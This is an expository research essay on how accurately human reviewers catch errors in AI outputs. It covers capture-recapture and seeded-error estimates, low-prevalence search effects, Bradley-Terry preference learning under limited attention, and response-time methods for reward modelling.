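The reviewers agree so often because they find the same easy errors, and the formula treats their agreement as a sign that they have found nearly everything. If d₁ and d₂ are the two reviewers' chances of finding a given error, the estimate comes to roughly

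$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar d_1 \bar d_2}{\bar d_1 \bar d_2 + \mathrm{Cov}(d_1,d_2)}$$

The bars denote averages over all the errors, and the covariance is positive when both reviewers tend to find the same ones. In the example, the covariance is 0.16, so the estimate is 80 × 0.25/0.41, or about 49.

Attention can also make the estimate too high. Suppose the 80 errors are divided equally between the table and the code, and the reviewers have different specialities. One finds 90% of the errors in the table and 10% of those in the code, and the other does the reverse. Each again finds 40 errors, but they have only 7.2 in common, so the estimate rises to 222. Reviewers who informally share out the work would inflate the estimate in the same way.

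The conference abstract *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* gives some evidence that misses aren't random. When people searched the same display twice, they missed the same target both times at a rate of 12.8%, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. The abstract attributes this to the target being well camouflaged, which would presumably affect two different people similarly.

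Software engineers have used capture–recapture to estimate how many faults remain after several people inspect the same design or code. In 2000, Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared these estimates with the faults in real inspection documents. With too few inspectors, none of the methods was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low. Briand and colleagues recommended methods that allow some faults to be harder to find than others.

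Estimating each part of a report separately removes the bias if the analyst can tell which parts hold the hidden errors. But in the example, two reviewers would both find only 0.4 hidden errors on average, so there would usually be no overlap to calculate from. If neither reviewer opens the appendix, the method provides no information about it. It's safer to treat a capture–recapture estimate as a lower limit, provided the reviewers read the same parts.

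### Planting errors

An organisation can measure reviewers' detection rate directly by seeding outputs with known errors. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the estimate is 70%, with a 95% interval from about 48% to 85%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 320 seeded errors.

The organisation can then estimate the total number of real errors by dividing the number caught by the detection rate. If reviewers caught 42 real errors, a detection rate of 70% implies 60 in total, of which they missed 18. Across the whole interval for the detection rate, the number missed could be anywhere from 7 to 45.

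The calculation works only if seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. If reviewers caught 70% of seeded errors and 42 real ones, the calculation estimates that they missed 18 real errors. If they actually caught only 40% of real errors, they missed 63. Yin and colleagues, who proposed seeded errors as a way to pay reviewers for effort, suggest that an organisation that can't alter the AI's output add tasks the AI is bound to get wrong. These errors are genuine, but the added tasks change the mix of work, so the detection rate may not apply to ordinary tasks.

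Rechecking a random sample of accepted outputs can reveal that seeded errors are easier to catch than real ones. Suppose reviewers catch 140 of 200 seeded errors (70%) and 42 real errors in 1,000 outputs, with no false alarms. If they catch real errors at the same rate, about 18 remain in the 958 accepted outputs, and a random sample of 150 should contain about three. If the checker finds eight, the number of missed errors is closer to 51, and the detection rate for real errors is closer to 45%.

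Seeding can also change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. If the AI's error rate is 1% and the organisation plants errors in another 5% of outputs, reviewers meet errors six times as often as before. In the search model with its usual values (five minutes to find an error on average and 590 minutes saved by catching one), a reviewer facing a 1% error rate should check for 0.8 minutes and would catch 15% of errors. At 6%, if a missed seed matters to the reviewer as much as a real error, they should check for nearly ten minutes and would catch 86%. The detection rate measured with seeding would therefore greatly overstate how many errors reviewers catch without it.

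Planting fewer errors reduces the problem but makes measurement slow. If 1% of outputs contain a planted error, reviewers have to check 2,000 outputs to be tested on 20 planted errors.

### Rare targets

Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner began this line of research with *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), in which volunteers looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects. Volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided much faster that there was no tool when tools were rare. In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues found the same pattern with realistic X-ray images of baggage.

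| Task | Missed when half of displays had a target | Missed when targets were rare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools among objects, 2005 | 7% | 30% (target in 1% of displays) |
| X-ray images of baggage, 2007 | 20% | 46% (2%) |
| Tools among objects, 2007 | 10% | 31% (2%) |
| The same, with a key to correct the last answer | 4% | 10% (2%) |
| Mammograms, 2013 | 12% | 30% (about 1%) |

The mammogram study is the most relevant to human review, because Evans and colleagues used seeded errors in ordinary professional work. They took 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without, gave them fictitious names and histories, and slipped them into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans showing cancer from about 0.3% to 1%. Radiologists learned that a scan was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report, and none said they had recognised one earlier.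 Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in one session of about three hours.

In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers. At least one of the six found each of those 15 in the later session, and all six found seven of them, so the cancers were visible. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because in the later session the radiologists knew they were in an experiment and that their answers would not affect any patient. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. It may instead have made them keener to do well, which would exaggerate the effect of rarity.

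### How much a change of threshold explains

One explanation is that people demand more evidence before reporting something rare, as they probably should. In signal detection terms, the threshold c rises while the ability to tell targets from non-targets, d′, stays the same, so people miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

Most laboratory evidence fits this. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which 40–60% of displays had a target with searches in which 1–30% did. The threshold was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare, but d′ did not reliably change. Professionals' thresholds shifted about as much as novices'. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which often happens when journals favour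 striking results. More than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons also could not be included because they lacked the necessary data.

A higher threshold explains the mammogram results less well. False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the later session, a difference that could be chance. Taken at face value, these figures and the miss rates give a d′ of 1.37 in the clinic and 1.79 in the session. If a higher threshold alone had cut false positives from 27% to 20%, misses would have risen only from 12% to about 17%. To explain all of the misses in the clinic, it would have had to cut false positives to about 10%, which is just about possible given that the study had only 50 healthy scans. Alternatively, the radiologists may have examined some scans less thoroughly in the clinic, as skipping parts of the material lowers the measured d′.

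People may miss more targets as targets become rarer without demanding more evidence, even when d′ stays constant. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, had 20 people look for tools in displays of objects, pressing one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Ten of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer. The ten without that key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of tools when 50%, 10% and 2% of displays contained one. Their false-alarm rates were 0.70%, 0.22% and 0.06%, so d′ works out at about 3.7 every time while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4, as it would if they had changed their threshold.

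People who could correct their responses did so for most of the rare tools they missed. When 2% of displays had a tool, they missed 27% of the tools before corrections and 10% after. In the cases they corrected, they had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key out of habit. In review terms, their reporting rate had fallen. An analyst with only hits and false alarms would have wrongly concluded that they had become more cautious about what counted as a tool.

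Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers answered in under three seconds on average, so their results apply best to quick decisions such as approving an agent's commands. A reviewer who has clicked "approve" fifty times may click it again just as they notice a dangerous command, and a short delay with an undo button would let them cancel the approval. This would help less with harder tasks. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe gave people a similar option in a search for guns and knives in realistic baggage images, people still missed a larger share of the weapons when weapons were rare.

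People also look at less when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which searchers looked at fewer objects per display as targets became less common. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes that people's thoughts drift more often during such searches. An organisation that blamed every miss on reviewers' threshold for flagging errors would overlook both problems, and asking reviewers to flag anything doubtful won't help with parts they never looked at.

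How often people miss a target seems to depend on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players look for 78 kinds of banned item in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but 27% of items from the 30 kinds that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. This evidence comes from game players, and the rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, reviewers who often correct an AI's arithmetic could be good at that but poor at noticing an invented source that appears in one report in a thousand. Seeding only arithmetic errors would then produce a high detection rate without revealing that reviewers tend to miss invented sources.

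### What makes people catch more rare targets

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues in 2007, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. Only one attempt worked. It interrupted the search with short bursts of displays in which targets were common and told people after each answer whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms.

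The improvement from a burst of frequent targets can last after targets become rare again. In *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, Hopkin reports a later experiment in which airport screeners worked through several sets of images, with banned objects rare in all but the fourth. The screeners found more of them in that set and kept performing better when the objects became rare again. An organisation could try the same by starting a reviewer's day with a batch full of seeded errors and showing the answers. It shouldn't use the results from that batch to estimate how well the reviewer normally detects errors.

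Feedback during ordinary work may instead increase the effect of rarity. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, rarity raised people's threshold for reporting a target by about one standard deviation more in studies that told them after each answer whether they were right, though the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.9. When targets are rare, nearly all such feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn not to expect anything. In some experiments on spotting road hazards and cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with feedback, but Fleck and Mitroff found it without any. Reviewers of AI output seldom learn at once whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback may overstate how much rarity affects them.

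Misleading feedback can also lower the threshold. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment by Kunar and colleagues in which people searching mammograms received summaries that exaggerated how many cancers they had missed. They became so ready to report cancer that the usual effect reversed. An employer that did this would have to deceive its reviewers and handle the extra false alarms.

Seeded errors may help less than adding another reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each scan.

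### Detection rates measured on AI outputs

In several of the controlled experiments described earlier, researchers knew where the errors in the AI outputs were and measured how many of those errors people caught.

| AI output | Share of errors caught |
| --- | --- |
| Silent defects in a coding agent's functions | 39% (28 of 71) |
| Wrong answers from a computer-use agent | 54% (13 of 24) |
| Planted errors in AI ratings of teaching videos | 44% |
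| One dangerous command among permission prompts | 13.6% |

If every judgment were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 29% to 51% for the coding agent and from 35% to 72% for the computer-use agent. The real uncertainty is larger because each participant made several judgments and the researchers used only a few different errors.

Averaging these figures would not give a general detection rate for AI outputs, because "caught" meant repairing code in one study and refusing a command in another. Errors were also far more common than most reviewers would encounter at work. A third of the coding tasks had a silent defect and half of the computer-use agent's answers were wrong, so these studies are more like the easier condition of a rare-target experiment, in which targets are common. I would expect the same people to miss a larger share of errors if only 1% of outputs were wrong.

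The dangerous command had the lowest detection rate, and it is also the closest to a rare target because it appeared among dozens of ordinary requests. But those testers had nothing of their own to lose, so the difference from the other studies can't all be due to rarity. To separate the effect of rarity from that of low personal stakes, an organisation could use the method of Evans and colleagues. It would slip a few known AI errors into its reviewers' ordinary work over several months, then later give the same reviewers the same errors in a batch where half the outputs are wrong.

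## Inferring preferences from choices made with limited attention

Suppose 60% of reviewers prefer answer A to answer B. The answers may be almost equally good, so that reviewers who studied both would still disagree. Or A may be much better, because B contains a serious error that few reviewers noticed. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same value difference in both cases, log(0.6/0.4), or 0.405.

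### Value, attention and defaults

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, separates these cases by adding two terms to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the difference in value that reviewers would see if they took in everything relevant. Attention, β, is zero or positive and measures how strongly that difference affects the choice. The default, η, is a pull towards one answer that is unrelated to Δ and may come from the answer's position on the screen or its fluent style. The tilted logit has the same form, with the tilt as the default and 1/θ as attention. Xing uses rational inattention to motivate the formula but does not derive it in general.

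"Attention" is a slightly misleading name for β, because it covers recognition as well as examination.

All three explanations below predict a 60–40 split.

| Explanation | Default | Attention | Value difference | Split with full attention and no default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is slightly better | 0 | 1 | 0.405 | 60–40 |
| A is much better, but few notice | 0 | 0.1 | 4.05 | 98–2 |
| A is worse, but looks better | 0.605 | 0.1 | −2 | 12–88 |

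Choices alone therefore can't identify reviewers' values, attention and defaults, no matter how many reviewers there are. Xing proves that for any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults fits the choices perfectly. A larger reward model can't solve this, because all these explanations fit the data equally well. A Bayesian prior would make some explanations more probable than others, but only because of what the analyst believed beforehand.

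If the defaults are zero and attention is above zero, the majority prefers the better answer in each pair, but the size of the difference remains unknown.

### What low attention costs in labels

Low attention also increases the number of reviewers needed to find out which answer is better. Suppose the true difference is 0.405 and there is no default. With attention 1, 60% of reviewers pick the better answer, and a majority vote of about 65 reviewers is right 95% of the time. With attention 0.1, only 51% pick the better answer, and about 6,600 reviewers are needed for the same accuracy.

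Xing shows that when βΔ is small, the minimum number of labels is proportional to 1/(βΔ)², whatever method of analysis is used. Dividing attention by ten therefore multiplies the minimum number of labels by a hundred.

Buying fewer, more careful judgments can therefore provide more information for the same money. If a reviewer who spends 20 minutes on a pair has ten times the attention of one who spends one minute, the careful label costs 20 times as much but provides about 100 times the information.

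The 6,600 labels also help only if the default is very close to zero. With attention 0.1, the value difference adds 0.04 to the log-odds. A default of 0.05 towards the worse answer would outweigh it, and more votes would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer. Randomising the order of the answers removes any default due to position, but not a default towards the more fluent answer.

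These results count against the common rule of sending pairs to more reviewers when the split is near 50–50. Labels on such pairs are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model, but extra labels are close to coin tosses if the split is even because nobody noticed the difference. Xing advises being especially suspicious of even splits where safety is at stake, since a subtle but dangerous flaw would produce one.

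### When no single score fits

Comparisons among three or more answers can sometimes show that something is wrong with the Bradley–Terry model. Because that model makes each pair's log-odds a difference between two scores, the log-odds around any closed loop must add up to zero:

$$\ell_{AB}+\ell_{BC}+\ell_{CA}=0$$

Here ℓ_AB is the log-odds of choosing A over B. If each log-odds is a difference in scores, the sum is (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − A), which is zero. Conversely, if the sum is zero around every loop, some set of scores fits all the comparisons exactly.

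Equal attention on every pair passes this test because it only multiplies all the differences by the same number, but unequal attention usually fails. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0, there are no defaults, and attention varies from pair to pair. The table shows one version of this example, which fits a Bradley–Terry model to equal numbers of comparisons of each pair.

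| Pair | Value difference | Attention | Reviewers choosing the better answer | Share predicted by the fitted scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

This could happen if B and C have the same layout, so that C's faults stand out beside B, while A has a different layout and is harder to compare with either.

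The majority is right about every pair, but the fitted scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, which puts B first. Scores can match all three results only if the log-odds around the loop sum to zero. Here they sum to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0, and the fit misses each result by 13 percentage points. B comes first because its decisive win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. An AI trained on these scores would learn to write answers like B.

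The fitted ranking also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. If the developer showed A and B together twice as often as each other pair, A would come first again, even though no reviewer had changed their mind.

Scores can pass the test and still measure value plus fluency, rather than value alone. This happens if every answer has its own fluency bonus and the default for a pair is the difference between the two answers' bonuses, because the sums are still zero.

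The test also needs many choices for each pair. Developers training a reward model usually collect one or a few, so they can apply the test only by pooling similar comparisons.

### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing ran the test on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a prompt to two anonymous language models and vote for the better reply. The data contain 57,477 contests among 64 models. Xing dropped the ties (31% of contests) and kept only the pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

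The part of the log-odds that no set of scores can fit made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Chance alone would produce some misfit, so Xing simulated 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model. The share averaged 2.5% in these simulations and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them (p = 0.008).

The finding is fairly robust to the minimum number of votes required per pair, with p = 0.046 at 50 votes and p = 0.008 at 200. It weakens to p = 0.06 if each tie counts as half a win for both models. No single loop of three models stands out, so the evidence comes from all the loops together.

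The misfit is tiny in practice. The best scores lose 0.0034 bits per vote compared with a perfect description of the win rates, and perhaps 0.0013 after allowing for noise, so a single score per model ranks these models nearly as well as anything could. But this doesn't show that the scores measure quality, because voters who all favoured fluent replies would also produce a small misfit.

Xing acknowledges that cycles can have causes other than unequal attention. Reviewers with different tastes can produce them even if everyone pays full attention. Suppose a third of reviewers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around the loop sum to 2.08. Mixing prompts has a similar effect if one model is better at code and another at poetry. The Arena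 data pool votes over both people and prompts, so they can't show how much of the misfit comes from attention.

### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe a more general form of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions, and many pairs of reward function and planner produce the same actions.

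If a user approves every command a coding agent proposes, we cannot infer their preferences from the approvals alone. The record would be the same whether they wanted the commands to run and acted accordingly, wanted to stop every command but reliably did the opposite, or did not care and clicked "approve" from habit.

Choosing the simplest explanation could lead an observer away from the truth. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that absurd explanations like these can be almost as simple as the simplest one possible. They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably more complex. Here, the sensible explanation might be that the user wants safe commands to run, reads the first few carefully and then loses concentration.

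Xing's model rules out a user who does the opposite of what they want, because attention can't be negative. It still allows for a user who doesn't care, whose attention is zero and whose choices all follow the default.

Some further assumptions do allow inference.

| Added assumption | What the choices then identify |
| --- | --- |
| No defaults, and attention always above zero | Which answer is better in each pair |
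| No defaults, and equal attention on every pair | Value differences, up to a common scale |
| No defaults, and full attention from a random group of reviewers given more help | Value differences, and everyone else's attention |

Experiments can make the last assumption plausible. Suppose ordinary reviewers split 60–40, and a randomly chosen group, given an hour, the sources and a working copy of the code, splits 98–2. The log-odds are about 0.4 for the ordinary reviewers and 4 for the second group, so ordinary attention is about a tenth of full attention and the difference in value is large. If the second group also splits 60–40, the answers are probably close in value. The help must not push reviewers towards either answer, which rules out telling them about B's error. Extra time also won't help if the interface never shows the relevant evidence.

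Even this experiment depends on the assumption that the judgment reviewers reach with help is what they really want. That is reasonable for factual errors, since hardly anyone wants to be misled, but less clearly so for matters of taste, where an hour of analysis might lead someone to abandon a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and no amount of behavioural data can confirm them.

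### What response times add

Many researchers hope that the time people take to choose will show how strong their preferences are. People tend to choose faster when one option seems much better than when the options seem close.

Xing looked for this pattern in a 2017 experiment by Tavares and colleagues. Across 31,854 trials, 25 people chose which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true difference, which ranged in steps from 0 to 3, was known.

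A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times are therefore more informative than single choices about the size of the difference, but it would take at least 29 of them to provide one bit.

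β also varied between participants in the experiment. Each step of difference added 0.45 to the log-odds of a correct choice for one participant and 2.70 for another. With a difference of one step, the first would be right 61% of the time and the second 94%.

Like a default, gaze was associated with choices even for a given true difference between the bars. Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, compared with an average of 1.14 for one step of true difference. Looking at a bar may make people more likely to choose it, but they may also look longer at the bar they are about to choose.

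### The drift-diffusion model

To turn response times into estimates of preference, researchers mostly use the drift-diffusion model from psychology. It assumes that a person comparing A and B keeps a running total of noisy evidence, which starts at zero. The total moves towards A at an average rate *v*, called the drift, and also fluctuates at random. The person chooses A if the total reaches a boundary at +*a*, and B if it reaches −*a*. A cautious person has a distant boundary, so they take longer and make fewer mistakes. (In this model *v* is a rate, not an answer's value, and *a* is no longer the share of outputs accepted.)

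If the random fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, the model gives

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad E[T]=\frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}$$

where T is the decision time. The choice probability is the Bradley–Terry rule with a value difference of 2*av*. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the mean choice is tanh(*av*), so dividing it by the mean time leaves a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean time}}=\frac{v}{a}$$

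Choices alone give only the product *av*. Adding response times also gives the ratio *v*/*a*, which is enough to determine both *v* and *a*. For example, if two pairs of answers both split 60–40, one after an average of 2 seconds and the other after 20, they have the same *av* but different *v*/*a*.

| | Quick pair | Slow pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mean choice | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mean time | 2 s | 20 s |
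| Ratio *v*/*a* | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Product *av* | 0.203 | 0.203 |
| Drift *v* | 0.142 | 0.045 |
| Boundary *a* | 1.42 | 4.50 |

The Bradley–Terry model would treat these pairs as identical. Under the drift-diffusion model, the evidence favours A about three times as strongly in the quick pair as in the slow one, where reviewers made up for the weaker evidence by being more cautious.

This conclusion assumes that the response times include only the time spent deciding. If the answers in the slow pair were longer and took an extra 18 seconds to read, the decision time would be 2 seconds for both pairs, and the drift would be the same. Psychologists call the rest of the response time non-decision time and often treat it as a constant. That may work for tilted bars, but reading time varies with the length of the text, so it can't be treated as a constant here.

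### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use the ratio to train reward models. They assume that everyone has the same boundary, which makes the ratio proportional to the drift. If they simply divided by a predicted mean time for each pair, any error in the prediction would distort the estimated preference. They therefore start with a rough estimate of preference from choices alone and use it to correct for the gap between the actual and predicted times. Small errors in the predicted time then have almost no effect on the result.

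Their variance formulas show where response times help. The table applies them to a single pair with a known boundary.

| Split | Choices without times that are as informative as one choice with a time |
| --- | --- |
| 60–40 | 1.03 |
| 90–10 | 2.0 |
| 99–1 | 10.8 |

When nearly everyone chooses A, another choice of A adds little information, but how quickly it was made still helps measure the strength of the preference. When choices split 60–40, response time is mainly useful for estimating the boundary, and it adds almost no precision if the analyst already knows the boundary. Sawarni and colleagues' method outperformed using choices alone in their experiments, including one with a large set of AI-generated images. But they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments don't test whether real people's response times follow that model.

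Response times can also help when reviewers have different tastes, which is the other explanation for cycles. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) use response times to estimate the average preference of a group of anonymous people who may each make only one choice. Suppose 70% of reviewers mildly prefer A, with a drift of 0.5, and 30% strongly prefer B, with a drift of −2. If the boundary is 1, A wins 52% of the votes, although the average drift of −0.25 favours B. The reviewers who prefer B take about half as long to choose, which the votes alone don't show.

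Echenique and colleagues weight each choice according to how long it took, and prove that the average of the weighted choices equals the average drift. With a boundary of 1, the weight is 1.01 for a choice made in half a second, 0.16 for one made in a second, and 0.004 for one made in two seconds. They also show how to estimate the boundary from the times if everyone has the same one. The quick and slow pairs above don't meet that condition, because their boundaries are 1.42 and 4.50. With a shared boundary, two pairs with the same split and no variation in taste would have had the same mean time.

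The steep weights are risky in review because a very fast click counts as evidence of a very strong preference. A click after a tenth of a second would get a weight of 9, even though the reviewer had almost certainly read nothing.

The method did well on 98 people's real choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. Echenique and colleagues compared their estimates with the average of separate estimates for each person. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement in direction, the estimate using response times scored about 0.998, and the estimate from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. Both estimates are very close to the benchmark, which itself came from a Bradley–Terry model of the same people's choices.

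*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses response times to help predict the choices of people who were not in the model's training data. Given a few of a new group's choices and response times, the model predicts other choices without retraining. Sun, Xu and Wei tested it on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods and received one food at random from each pair they chose. With 16 examples from an unseen group, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly using response times and 63.1% without them. With four examples, the figures were 60.5% and 58.1%.

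If a new person's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can learn that person's preferences from enough of those choices. Sun and colleagues say it is fundamentally impossible to adapt to new people from choices alone, but their proof covers only a simplified network that must use one fixed linear rule for everyone.

### Response times on AI-written text

Judging two AI answers differs from choosing food or money because people have to read the answers first. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested response times on judgments of AI answers in *ResponseRank*, using MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared pairs of answers and four judged each pair.

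Their method makes weaker assumptions than the drift-diffusion model. It groups similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator on texts of similar length, and assumes only that faster choices within a group tend to reflect stronger preferences. It then trains the reward model to give larger score differences to the faster comparisons in each group. In simulations with known preferences, it needed 61% to 83% as much data to match the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

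However, the method didn't help when it used real response times. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the times were too noisy, because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, fill in categories and justify their choice. A simpler task might give better results, but for now this is a reason not to assume that the findings for food and money carry over to text.

The same method worked better when it ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed. This raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking them by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could be chance.

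Agreement among annotators is a useful signal, but it depends on what they notice as well as what they value. Four annotators will disagree if the difference between two answers is small, but also if it is large and only two of them notice it. If all four miss an error in the more fluent answer, they may agree completely, and the method will treat their mistake as a strong preference.

### Drift still mixes value with ease of noticing

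Drift has the same problem. It measures how quickly evidence builds up in favour of an answer, which depends on how much better the answer is and on how easily the reviewer can see that it's better. If *s* is this ease of noticing, then *v* = *s*Δ, the log-odds are 2*as*Δ, and attention in Xing's model is 2*as*. Response times can separate the boundary *a* from the drift, but not *s* from Δ. In the quick pair, a drift of 0.142 could come from a value difference of 0.142 that is easy to see (*s* = 1), or from one of 1.42 that is ten times harder to see (*s* = 0.1).

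Xing suggests that response times could distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that reviewers failed to detect. If the drift-diffusion model is right, response times alone can't do this, because both cases have a low drift rate and so produce slow, nearly even choices. The experiment with tilted bars doesn't show whether response times can separate the two cases, because a bigger difference in angle was always easier to see.

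Response times may even strengthen a wrong conclusion. Suppose reviewers take an average of 5 seconds, and 90% of them choose a fluent answer with a hidden error. The estimated drift is 0.42 towards the fluent answer, about three times the drift in the quick pair. The analyst would infer a strong preference, but the reviewers were quick only because they hadn't looked for errors.

A better test would vary an error's seriousness and its visibility separately. Researchers could plant one error in each answer, either serious or trivial, and put it in the opening sentence for some reviewers and in a footnote for others. If reviewers' choices split the same way and took the same time for a serious error in the footnote as for a trivial one in the opening sentence, response times would not have separated how much reviewers care about an error from how easily they notice it. If the times differed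 consistently, researchers could use the pattern to estimate both, at least for errors of that kind.
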